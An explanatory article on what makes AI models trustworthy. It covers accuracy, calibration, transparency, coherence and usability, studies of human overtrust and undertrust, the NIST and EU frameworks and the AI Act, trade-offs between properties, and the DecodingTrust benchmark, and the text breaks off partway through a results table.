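# Trustworthiness of AI models as a combination of accuracy, transparency, coherence and usability

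## What trustworthiness means and what its dimensions are

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. For example, a model might turn a photograph of an eardrum into a diagnosis, while the large language models behind chatbots turn a typed question into a written answer. A model is trustworthy for a given use when its properties make it reasonable to rely on it for that use. Researchers and public bodies usually divide trustworthiness into several properties, or dimensions, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Four common dimensions are accuracy (whether the outputs are correct), transparency (whether anyone can find out how the system works), coherence (whether its statements agree with each other and with what people already know) and usability (whether the people who need it can get their work done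 with it).

The term "trustworthy" came to AI from an older field, trustworthy computing. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces that field to a 1999 report of the US National Academies and a memo on trustworthy products that Bill Gates sent to Microsoft's staff in January 2002. She argues that learned models made the problem harder because they are probabilistic and must work on unseen data.

### Trust and trustworthiness

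Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines both in terms of a "contract", which is whatever the user is counting on, such as correct diagnoses or equal treatment of different groups. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts being worse off if it does not. Under this definition, trust is only possible when the user has something to lose.

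Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) give an example of trust without trustworthiness in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They collected 150 medical questions from an online service where doctors answer patients, generated a second set of answers with a language model, and asked four physicians to grade the model's answers. By those grades, 44% of the AI answers had low accuracy. Members of the public then read doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, and could not tell which were the doctors' and which were the model's. They rated the inaccurate answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the advice. This evidence is limited because the "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the graders had marked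 only "maybe", and because the participants were not ill, so they expressed a willingness to trust rather than trust with something at stake.

A study in ear medicine suggests the opposite problem, in which a system gets less trust than it deserves. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested an image model that got the main diagnosis right in 95.0% of 100 photographs. Three professors of otology, working alone, averaged 78.7%. Three months later they read the same images with the model's diagnosis shown. In 76 readings their earlier diagnosis had differed from the model's. They rejected its advice in 26 of these, and were wrong in 15 of the 26. Their final accuracy was 89.7%, still below the model's. They saw no confidence level or explanation with the diagnosis, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad.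 Three people are too few to support conclusions about professors in general.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls the two mismatches overtrust and undertrust. A subtler failure occurs when the amount of trust is right but its cause is wrong. Jacovi and Miller describe a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. The model may well be good, since a generous budget tends to buy both a good model and a polished interface, but the trust is unwarranted because the user would still trust the model if it got worse. They propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If the trust does not change, it was not based on the model's quality.

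Some philosophers would object to calling AI models trustworthy, because they think people trust each other and merely rely on machines. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) draws that distinction, but also reports the rival view of Simion and Kelp, who hold that an artefact can be trustworthy by meeting the norms that come with its function. This dispute has little effect on how trust is measured, since experimenters record whether people are willing to rely on a system. A more practical problem is that "trustworthiness" is used in two senses. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that some writers use the word for an objective attribute of the system and others for the user's perception of that attribute.

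What people do is a further matter again. In a small pilot study with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations and accepted half of them anyway. So researchers also measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions, saw the answer of a language model with its cited sources, and could then change their minds. Two rates are needed:

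- Among decisions where the physician began wrong and the model was right, the share in which the physician switched to the model's answer. This was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Among decisions where the physician began right and the model was wrong, the share in which the physician held firm. This was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always follows the machine would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. It rose from 70.8% to 82.6% in this experiment, and would still have risen if the physicians had abandoned somewhat more of their own correct answers.

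### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are correct on the task and data that matter. Developers usually measure it as the share of correct answers on test cases kept out of training. When one kind of error does more harm than another, as with a missed cancer, they count misses and false alarms separately. These measurements require only the model and an answer key. Test scores indicate how accurate a model will be in use only if the test cases resemble the ones users will bring, and Jacovi and Miller accordingly hold that the evaluation must itself be trustworthy.

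Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%. If 80 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are correct, the gaps are 10 points and 0 points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The developer can compute it from the same test set.

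Calibration does not replace accuracy. A model that says "50%" before every answer to a yes-or-no question, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated and useless. But it can make a mediocre model usable. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that does no better overall than a coin toss, but is reliably right on one recognisable kind of case. Once users can identify those cases they have good reason to rely on it there. (Writers on trust also speak of "calibrated trust", by which they mean that a person trusts a system as much as it deserves. That is a fact about a person and a system together, and a well-calibrated model does not guarantee it.)

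### Three things that go by the name of transparency

In the broad sense, transparency is the availability of information about how a system works and how its makers built it. An outsider can assess it with a checklist that covers whether the developer has published the training data, the test results and the known faults. Interpretability is narrower and refers to how well a person can understand the way the model turns inputs into outputs. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) points out that a system can be transparent without being interpretable, and large neural networks are the obvious example. Even if a company publishes all of a network's billions of internal numbers, people may still be unable to follow how it reached an answer.

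Much confusion comes from using "transparent" for three separate things.

An *interpretable model* is one whose actual workings a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet that adds up points. Developers often measure interpretability by counting the model's rules, branches or input variables. These counts are easy to get, but they only approximate how well people can follow the model. Testing that directly requires a study in which people see new inputs and try to predict what the model will do. The audience also matters. Jacovi and Miller observe that a layperson gains little from a simple model of an expert task, because she doesn't know what good reasoning on that task looks like.

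An *explanation added afterwards* is an account of a model's output, created in a separate step after the output itself. Such an explanation leaves the model as opaque as before, whether it is a ranked list of influential factors, a highlighted region of an image, or a paragraph that a language model generates to explain its answer.

A *legible answer* is a written solution that a reader can easily check. A proof with its steps set out is legible whether it came from a person, a neural network or a lucky guess, and it doesn't have to show how it was produced. The natural way to measure legibility is by how often and how quickly readers with limited time can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

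An explanation added after the fact may be untrue, a problem that an interpretable model does not have. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it seems. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the explanation given may be low income. If raising the income on the form does not change the refusal, but changing the postcode reverses it, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds to the clerk. A developer can run that kind of test without users, but measuring plausibility requires asking readers. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, warn that language models in particular often come with after-the-fact explanations that do not match how the output was produced.

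Plausible material changes what people do. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. Like an account of how the model works, a citation gives the reader a reason to believe the answer. When the model was wrong and the physicians had started out right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not assign convincing citations at random, so physicians already leaning towards the wrong answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, apparent support was generally a good sign that the model was right, which is why it did harm when it misled physicians. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supportive citation, against 65.8% where they found none.

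In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) sensibly conclude from earlier findings of this sort that transparency lets people judge whether a system deserves trust, but is not in itself a reason to trust it.

### Coherence

Coherence is the least settled of the four. It means agreement among statements, and writers differ over which statements have to agree.

Coherence can mean three kinds of agreement. The first is agreement *within a single answer*. An answer that gives a patient's age as 40 in the first line and 60 in the last is incoherent in this sense, and readers or a second program can count such contradictions. The second is agreement *across equivalent questions*, which the developer measures by rewording the same question several times and recording how often the answer stays the same. The third is agreement *with what is already known*, which requires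 reference facts or expert judges to check.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of conflicting answers to equivalent questions. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

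Measuring coherence in this sense gives an upper bound on accuracy. When two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. So if a model contradicts itself on a fraction *d* of reworded pairs, at least *d*/2 of its answers are wrong, and its accuracy on those questions cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2. For example, a developer who finds that a model contradicts itself on 20% of pairs knows, without an answer key, that it is at most 90% accurate on those questions. High coherence does not guarantee high accuracy, however, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every rewording.

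In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) draw on social science research to say that good explanations agree with general knowledge and the user's expectations. This agreement makes an explanation easier to accept, but judging explanations this way also favours plausible ones, since a true but surprising explanation would score badly.

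### Usability

Usability is how well particular people can reach their goals with the system, judged by their results and the time and effort required. It is usually measured by the share of users who complete a task correctly and how long they take, neither of which can be determined from the model alone.

A model can be accurate without being useful, as the main experiment by Bean and colleagues shows. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants worked with one of three language models released in 2024, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than in the group without the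 models.

The losses came in stages. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not help much, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results tracked those of real people only weakly. Newer models may ask better questions and narrow the gap, but only another study with users can establish whether they do.

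### No agreed list

There is hardly a standard definition of trustworthiness, and none consists of exactly these four dimensions. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers that mention trust in their abstracts and found a definition, explicit or implied, in only 18, though some of the others were inaccessible. The 18 definitions differed, but the most common elements were transparency, explainability and reliability. The US standards agency NIST and the European Union each have an official list of dimensions, and these differ too.

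Wing gives one of the longer lists. She takes reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability from trustworthy computing. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, and ethical collection and use of data, followed by "others, yet to be identified". She pairs each property with a plain question, such as "Can a human use it easily?" for usability. She acknowledges that the properties overlap and that some, including transparency, may never have a formal definition, which would limit what anyone could prove about a model.

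Paterakis and colleagues also arrive at four dimensions, but theirs are explainability, stability, responsibility and human-centred design. Stability combines robustness with reproducibility, responsibility covers fairness and accountability, and a human-centred system explains the whole process and lets the user ask questions. Accuracy is not a separate dimension, perhaps because the framework is about explaining models and treats their performance as one of the things to explain. They define trustworthiness as the "ability of the system to be trusted by the user", which is odd because a persuasive but unreliable chatbot would meet that definition.

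Steinmetz and colleagues, from US national laboratories, come closest to combining accuracy, transparency, coherence and usability, with five dimensions each graded from level 1 to level 4. The performance levels describe how well performance has been measured rather than how good it is, so a mediocre model can reach the top level if its developers know its errors thoroughly and have also measured how people perform with it. The usability levels grade the system itself, and the top one requires an interface that is intuitive, adaptive and tailored to the individual analyst.

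| | Wing | Steinmetz and colleagues | Paterakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Performance | No separate dimension |
| Transparency, interpretability | Two separate entries | Transparency, including explainability | Explainability |
| Coherence | No entry; robustness is nearest | "Consistency", spread over performance, transparency and usability | Partly reproducibility, within stability |
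| Usability | Usability | Usability | Human-centred design |
| Other matters | Safety, security, privacy, fairness and more | Bias and robustness; safety and security | Responsibility |

Of the four dimensions, coherence fits the three proposals worst. None gives it a heading, although all of them include parts of it. Calling a model trustworthy because it is accurate, transparent, coherent and usable therefore relies on a selection of dimensions that leaves out fairness, privacy and security.

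### Comparing models on several dimensions

With the dimensions fixed, a model becomes a list of four scores. Here are three invented ones, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Transparency | Coherence | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 84 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| C | 81 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B dominates C because it ties on coherence and is better on the other three dimensions, so someone who cares only about these four dimensions has no reason to pick C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more accurate while B is more transparent and more coherent. A model that no other model dominates is called Pareto optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. All such models together form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of A and B.

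The comparison uses only the order of the scores within each column, so it does not matter whether ten points of accuracy are equivalent to ten points of transparency. However, it can rank one model above another only when the first is at least as good in every column. The result also depends on which dimensions are included. If a privacy column were added and C came first in it, C would return to the frontier, and with enough columns nearly every model would be best at something. Measurement error can also affect the result, since a five-point lead in usability might come from a study of twenty people and disappear in the next one.

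The frontier depends on which models exist. If someone builds a model with A's accuracy and B's scores on the other dimensions, both A and B leave the frontier. A trade-off between two particular models therefore does not prove that accuracy and transparency inherently conflict. It may exist only because nobody has found a better method yet.

Such conflicts are common in practice. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that researchers want fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and sound uncertainty estimates all at once, but develop methods for each in isolation, and that these methods tend to interfere with one another when combined. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes such objectives as hard to achieve together, especially without losing performance.

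When no model is best on every dimension, the scores alone can't determine which one to choose. A weighted sum would combine the four scores into one, but a person must set the weights. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) rejects a single scale because an officer may learn nothing about a weapons-targeting system's moral characteristics from knowing that it is capable and reliable, and a combined rating would hide the difference. For Steinmetz and colleagues, the choice depends on the user, since an analyst working on nuclear nonproliferation has different needs from a curious student. Users can choose only if the developer has released more than one model. Given both A and B, the student might reasonably take A, and the analyst, who has to defend her conclusions to others, might want B.

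## The NIST framework and other official lists

Several public bodies have published lists of what makes an AI system trustworthy. An influential one comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. It released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. Use of it is voluntary, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page makes clear. The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics:

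- valid and reliable: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for what it does;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means for them;
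- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

### Why two of the seven have a special place

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST argues for this only briefly, but a hospital, for example, would have no reason to rely on a tumour-detection system that misses most tumours, however secure and well documented it is. NIST places accuracy under this heading and says that measurements of it should use test cases that represent the expected conditions of use, consider false positives and false negatives, and take account of people and the system working together. Accuracy alone is not enough, since NIST also counts "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable.

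"Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box in the diagram because it relates to all the others. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. But transparency matters partly because outsiders will struggle to find out whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep checking as it changes. Accountability also depends on transparency, since a person harmed by a wrong output usually needs information to seek redress. NIST adds, less convincingly, that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding. The physicians who dropped correct answers after seeing supportive citations also had more confidence in the model, but that confidence was misplaced.

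NIST's terms can confuse readers familiar with the research literature. For NIST, transparency is about "what happened", explainability is about "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability is about "why", that is, what the output means to the user. Researchers usually use "interpretability" for something closer to what NIST calls explainability.

### The trade-offs NIST names

NIST states openly that the characteristics can conflict. It names four conflicts in particular:

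- *Interpretability and privacy.* NIST gives no mechanism, but one is easy to imagine: a model that explains a decision by pointing to similar past cases may reveal something about the people in them.
- *Accuracy and interpretability.* The most accurate available model may be one that nobody can follow.
- *Privacy and accuracy.* When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can in turn affect fairness. A method that blurs individual records, for example, may blur a small group out of sight.
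- *Accuracy and robustness.* Robustness is a system's ability to keep up its performance in varied circumstances, and tuning a model closely to one set of conditions can weaken it elsewhere.

NIST gives limited guidance on resolving these conflicts. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but what to do about it depends on the values at stake in the setting. Whoever decides should do so transparently and be able to justify the choice. People must also choose the metrics and thresholds. NIST recommends consulting subject experts and a broad range of affected parties. It also treats whether to use AI at all as part of the decision, so an organisation that dislikes every available compromise can choose not to deploy a system.

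NIST writes in the chapter that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It is very unlikely to intend this as a formula for combining scores, because it also says that the characteristics rarely all apply and that some matter more than others in a given situation. Read literally, the line would mean judging each model by its lowest score. The invented models A, B and C had lowest scores of 40, 65 and 60, so B would rank first, however large A's lead in accuracy. This rule would also need a common scale on which 40 for transparency is really worse than 65 for usability.

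### Revisions since 2023

The 2023 text still appears to be current in early December 2026, though NIST is revising it. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's summary of that instruction does not mention dropping any of the seven characteristics. Fairness looks the most likely to be affected, since the 2023 text explains it partly in terms of equity.

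NIST also published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water, in April 2026. Readers looking for these documents may find unfamiliar wording, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's topic page is now *Super intelligence* (2017), but at the end of September it still listed the framework under its old name.

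### The European list and the ISO definition

The European Union's list is older. On 8 April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission presented guidelines under which trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page records. The group then set out seven requirements, which it did not regard as a complete list:

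- people oversee the system and remain free to make their own choices;
- the system is safe and technically robust;
- it protects privacy, and those responsible manage its data properly;
- it is transparent;
- it treats people fairly, does not discriminate and allows for their diversity;
- it serves the wellbeing of society and the environment;
- someone is accountable for it.

Most of this overlaps with NIST's list. The clearest additions are human oversight and the wellbeing of society and the environment, which concern how people use a system and how it affects the world more than the model itself. Accuracy falls under technical robustness and has no heading of its own.

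The experts also handled conflicts a little differently. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blogger's summary, reports that they accepted trade-offs in some cases, such as predictive policing, where preventing harm may reduce people's autonomy. But they held that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything. This filters out any system that violates dignity, however accurate it is, before any weighing begins. The filter is incomplete because the guidelines do not list all the absolute rights.

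The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose definitions of accuracy and reliability NIST borrows, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A note to the definition lists characteristics only as examples, among them reliability, safety, transparency and usability. The definition resembles the idea of a contract in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi and colleagues, because what the system has to do depends on what people are counting on. Since the definition requires verifiability, a persuasive but unreliable chatbot would fail to meet it, even though it might win its users' trust. The definition is weaker where it relies on expectations, because people who have only ever used poor systems may expect very little. Different stakeholders may also expect incompatible things, and the definition does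 not settle whose expectations prevail. For example, a bank may want the most accurate credit model available, while its customers want one whose refusals they can understand and contest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants is a deployer.

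The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no numerical threshold. It would be hard to choose one that suited both exam marking and border control, so the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods instead.

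The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Information on the system's ability to explain its output is required only "where applicable". The Act therefore does not seem to require an interpretable model, and a well-documented opaque one might comply if deployers could still use its output properly. Article 13 also covers only transparency to deployers, so a job applicant ranked by the software has to rely on other parts of the Act.

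Neither duty applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and all its rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to oversee and assess systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

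- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this delay did not extend to a separate set of transparency duties, which cover systems that talk directly to people or produce synthetic media. Providers whose synthetic-media systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These duties are meant to let people know that they are dealing with AI, which is a much more limited kind of transparency than Article 13 describes.

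### Coherence and usability under other names

Neither coherence nor usability is a heading in the NIST framework, the EU guidelines or the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although ISO's examples include usability. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| | NIST framework | EU expert group | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Within "valid and reliable" | Within technical robustness and safety | "Appropriate" level, which the provider must declare |
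| Transparency | Two characteristics, one for transparency and one for explanation | One requirement | Enough for deployers to interpret and use the output |
| Coherence | Nearest are reliability and robustness | Nearest is reproducibility, within robustness | Nearest is consistent performance |
| Usability | Scattered remarks on users and on people working with AI | Nearest is accessibility, within diversity | Instructions that deployers can understand |

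The substitutes for coherence are weaker than they look, because they concern the level of performance and not whether answers agree. Suppose a developer puts 100 yes-or-no questions to a model in two wordings, and it gets 80 right each time. If it fails on questions 1 to 20 in one wording and on questions 21 to 40 in the other, it contradicts itself on 40 of the 100. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss these contradictions, because the rate is 80% in both wordings.

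Usability is narrowed in a similar way. The Act requires that deployers can understand the instructions, which doesn't ensure that they can get their work done with the system. NIST comes closer by recommending that accuracy measures consider people and AI working together, but it sets no test of whether users reach their goals. In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did far worse with the language models than the models did alone. A developer could therefore truthfully declare the models' own score and still tell a buyer very little about how well people would do with them.

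### A list without a method

A natural complaint about all these lists is that they don't show how to weigh one property against another. An agency choosing between an accurate, opaque model and a less accurate, transparent one learns from NIST that both properties matter and that it should balance them. Two agencies facing this choice could make opposite decisions, and each could say that it had followed the framework. Test suites such as DecodingTrust and TrustLLM score language models on similar properties, but the scores do not determine how much each property should count.

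NIST says that the right balance among the characteristics depends on context. This is correct, since a film recommender and a system that advises on bail need different weights, and any fixed formula would be wrong for at least one of them. But NIST does not provide a method for choosing the weights in a particular context. It mainly recommends procedural steps, such as consulting widely, setting thresholds openly and giving reasons. These steps are useful because they make bad decisions easier to challenge, but they do not ensure a good decision. NIST is aware of this gap and has asked researchers for guidance on trade-offs among the characteristics.

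### Why measuring a trade-off does not settle it

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that measurement alone can't fill the gap, because a trade-off between two measured properties of a model need not be a trade-off between the values behind them. On this view, even if a developer shows that an interpretable model is four points less accurate, the agency has more to decide than whether interpretability is worth four points.

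The argument starts from an exact account of where such trade-offs come from. Take all the models a developer could train for a task, and then only those that meet some extra condition, such as being simple enough to follow. The smaller group lies inside the larger one, so its best model can at most equal the best model overall:

lowest error among interpretable models ≥ lowest error among all models

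Usually many models do almost equally well. Fazelpour calls a model accurate if its error is within a small margin of the best. Suppose the lowest possible error is 10% and the margin is one percentage point. If an interpretable model has an error of 10.5%, it counts as accurate, and choosing it adds only half a point of error. If the best interpretable model has an error of 14%, no model is both interpretable and accurate, and choosing an interpretable one adds at least four points. Someone has to find out which case holds for a particular task, and Fazelpour warns against assuming in advance that interpretability means giving up accuracy.

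Even when there appears to be a trade-off, the measures involved may not capture what matters. Developers often cannot measure what an institution cares about, so they train the model on a stand-in. In one well-known American case, a model meant to find patients with great healthcare needs was trained to predict how much money was spent on their care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A model could predict spending very accurately and still misjudge need, so a change that lowered its measured accuracy might have made it both fairer and better at identifying need. Measures of interpretability can also fail to capture what they are meant to. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in a prediction after learning that it came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was supposed to earn their trust.

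Models also often advise people instead of deciding alone, and then the accuracy that matters is that of the person and the model together. A less accurate model can make this combined accuracy higher. In an invented example, one model is right in 90 of 100 cases, but its errors look just like its successes, so a doctor accepts everything and makes 90 correct diagnoses. Another model is right in only 88 cases, but the doctor understands it well enough to recognise the 12 doubtful ones and diagnoses nine of them correctly herself, which brings the total to 97.

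This is Fazelpour's answer to Alex London, an ethicist who argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy and reliability ahead of explanation. If the goal is accurate decisions, doctors may do better with a somewhat less accurate model that they understand. Fazelpour concedes that some explanations added afterwards make experts less vigilant.

The comparison is harder still because models and their effects change over time. An update can raise a model's overall accuracy but introduce errors in cases where users had rightly learned to rely on it. An update that keeps the model reliable in those cases may score lower on tests but still lead to better decisions. Delayed effects can also turn an apparent gain into a harm. If a lender equalises approval rates between groups by granting loans to people who cannot repay them, the defaults damage the borrowers' credit records and may widen the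 original gap.

Fazelpour establishes that a sacrifice in the model can serve both values, but not that it usually does. Most of the support consists of individual cases, and finding out whether a new system is one of them requires a trial with its actual users, which takes far more resources than running a test set. Hard choices also remain. Fazelpour notes that giving more people a say in a system's design can improve decisions but also delay them. Still, the argument reveals a weakness in documentation of the kind Article 13 requires. A deployer will receive the model's tested accuracy and a description of the oversight measures, but the listed contents do not include how accurate people are when they use the system.

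### Trustworthiness as competence at a task

In *U-Trustworthy Models. Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) define trustworthiness by a single property instead of a list. They start with a formula from the philosophy of trust, "A trusts B to do X". Because they are interested in the model and not the user's attitude, they remove A and ask when B is trustworthy to do X.

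Their answer covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The model gives each case a score, and the decision-maker acts on every case above some cut-off. A utility function states how good or bad each result is, for example how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to treat a healthy one. Write *M*(*f*, *U*) for the highest average utility that anyone could get from model *f* under utility function *U*, using the best cut-off. Then a model *g* is U-trustworthy for a class of utility functions if

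*M*(*g*, *U*) ≥ *M*(*f*, *U*) for every other model *f* and every *U* in the class.

In other words, no other model would serve the decision-maker better, whichever of those utility functions she has. Vashistha and Farahi call this competence. They add two conditions, reliance (a best decision rule exists) and confidence (test data support the claim of competence).

They then prove that a model meets the definition if it puts cases in the right order, from least to most likely, even if the scores themselves are badly wrong. Suppose three patients have true risks of 10%, 40% and 80%, and a model scores them 1%, 2% and 3%. The model is miscalibrated, yet a cut-off between any two scores separates the patients exactly as the true risks would. A model that gives all three the average risk of 43% is calibrated but cannot separate them. Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient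 for U-trustworthiness. In simulations on 400 artificial data sets, a miscalibrated model with the right order matched the best possible utility, while a calibrated model, which the researchers had built to mislead, consistently fell short.

For real models, Vashistha and Farahi recommend a measure of ranking called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They tested it by predicting which households in US survey data own their homes. Logistic regression had the higher accuracy (0.736, against 0.731 for a method called random forest), but the random forest had the higher AUC (0.797 against 0.788). With the best cut-off for each, the random forest also had the higher utility (0.744 against 0.739), though this lead is small given the stated uncertainty of 0.004 on each figure. The theorem also gives AUC less support than it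 may seem to, because it concerns models that rank perfectly. When two models rank imperfectly, the one with the higher AUC can still be worse for a particular balance of misses and false alarms.

The definition leaves out a lot, much of which Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge. It does not cover tasks with more than two outcomes, or uses that need a true estimate of risk. A doctor who tells the third patient that her risk is 3% has badly misinformed her, even if the decision to treat is right. Because the definition leaves out the user, it also omits usability and transparency. It does not cover agreement among a model's statements either. Finally, a model can be the best possible and still not be good enough to rely on. A model that always answers 50% for a fair coin toss is U-trustworthy because no model could do better, even though its answer does not help anyone predict the toss.

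Within its limits, the approach lets people who disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is use the same U-trustworthy model with different cut-offs. They still have to choose the cut-offs, and Vashistha and Farahi treat the choice of utility function as a question of fairness, which is outside their definition of trustworthiness.

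## How benchmark scores are combined into one ranking

NIST lets each organisation decide how much each property should count. Anyone who ranks AI models by their benchmark scores makes the same decision, even if they only take a plain average. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a rule for scoring the answers. Two benchmarks for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, give separate scores for several properties related to trust, and researchers have since tried various ways to combine such scores into one ranking.

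### What DecodingTrust and TrustLLM measured

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and also six smaller models that anyone could download. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions, with higher scores always better:

- toxicity: how well the model avoids writing abusive text;
- stereotype bias: how rarely it agrees with stereotypes about groups of people;
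- adversarial robustness: its accuracy on texts that someone has altered to fool it;
- out-of-distribution robustness: how well it copes with unfamiliar material, such as Shakespearean English or events after its training;
- robustness to adversarial demonstrations: its accuracy when the worked examples in the prompt are misleading;
- privacy: how rarely it reveals personal details from its training data or the conversation;
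- machine ethics: how well it recognises wrongdoing, including when the prompt tries to mislead it;
- fairness: how small the gap is between its predictions for different groups.

The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 41.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 | 28.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 77.0 | 87.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 64.0 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
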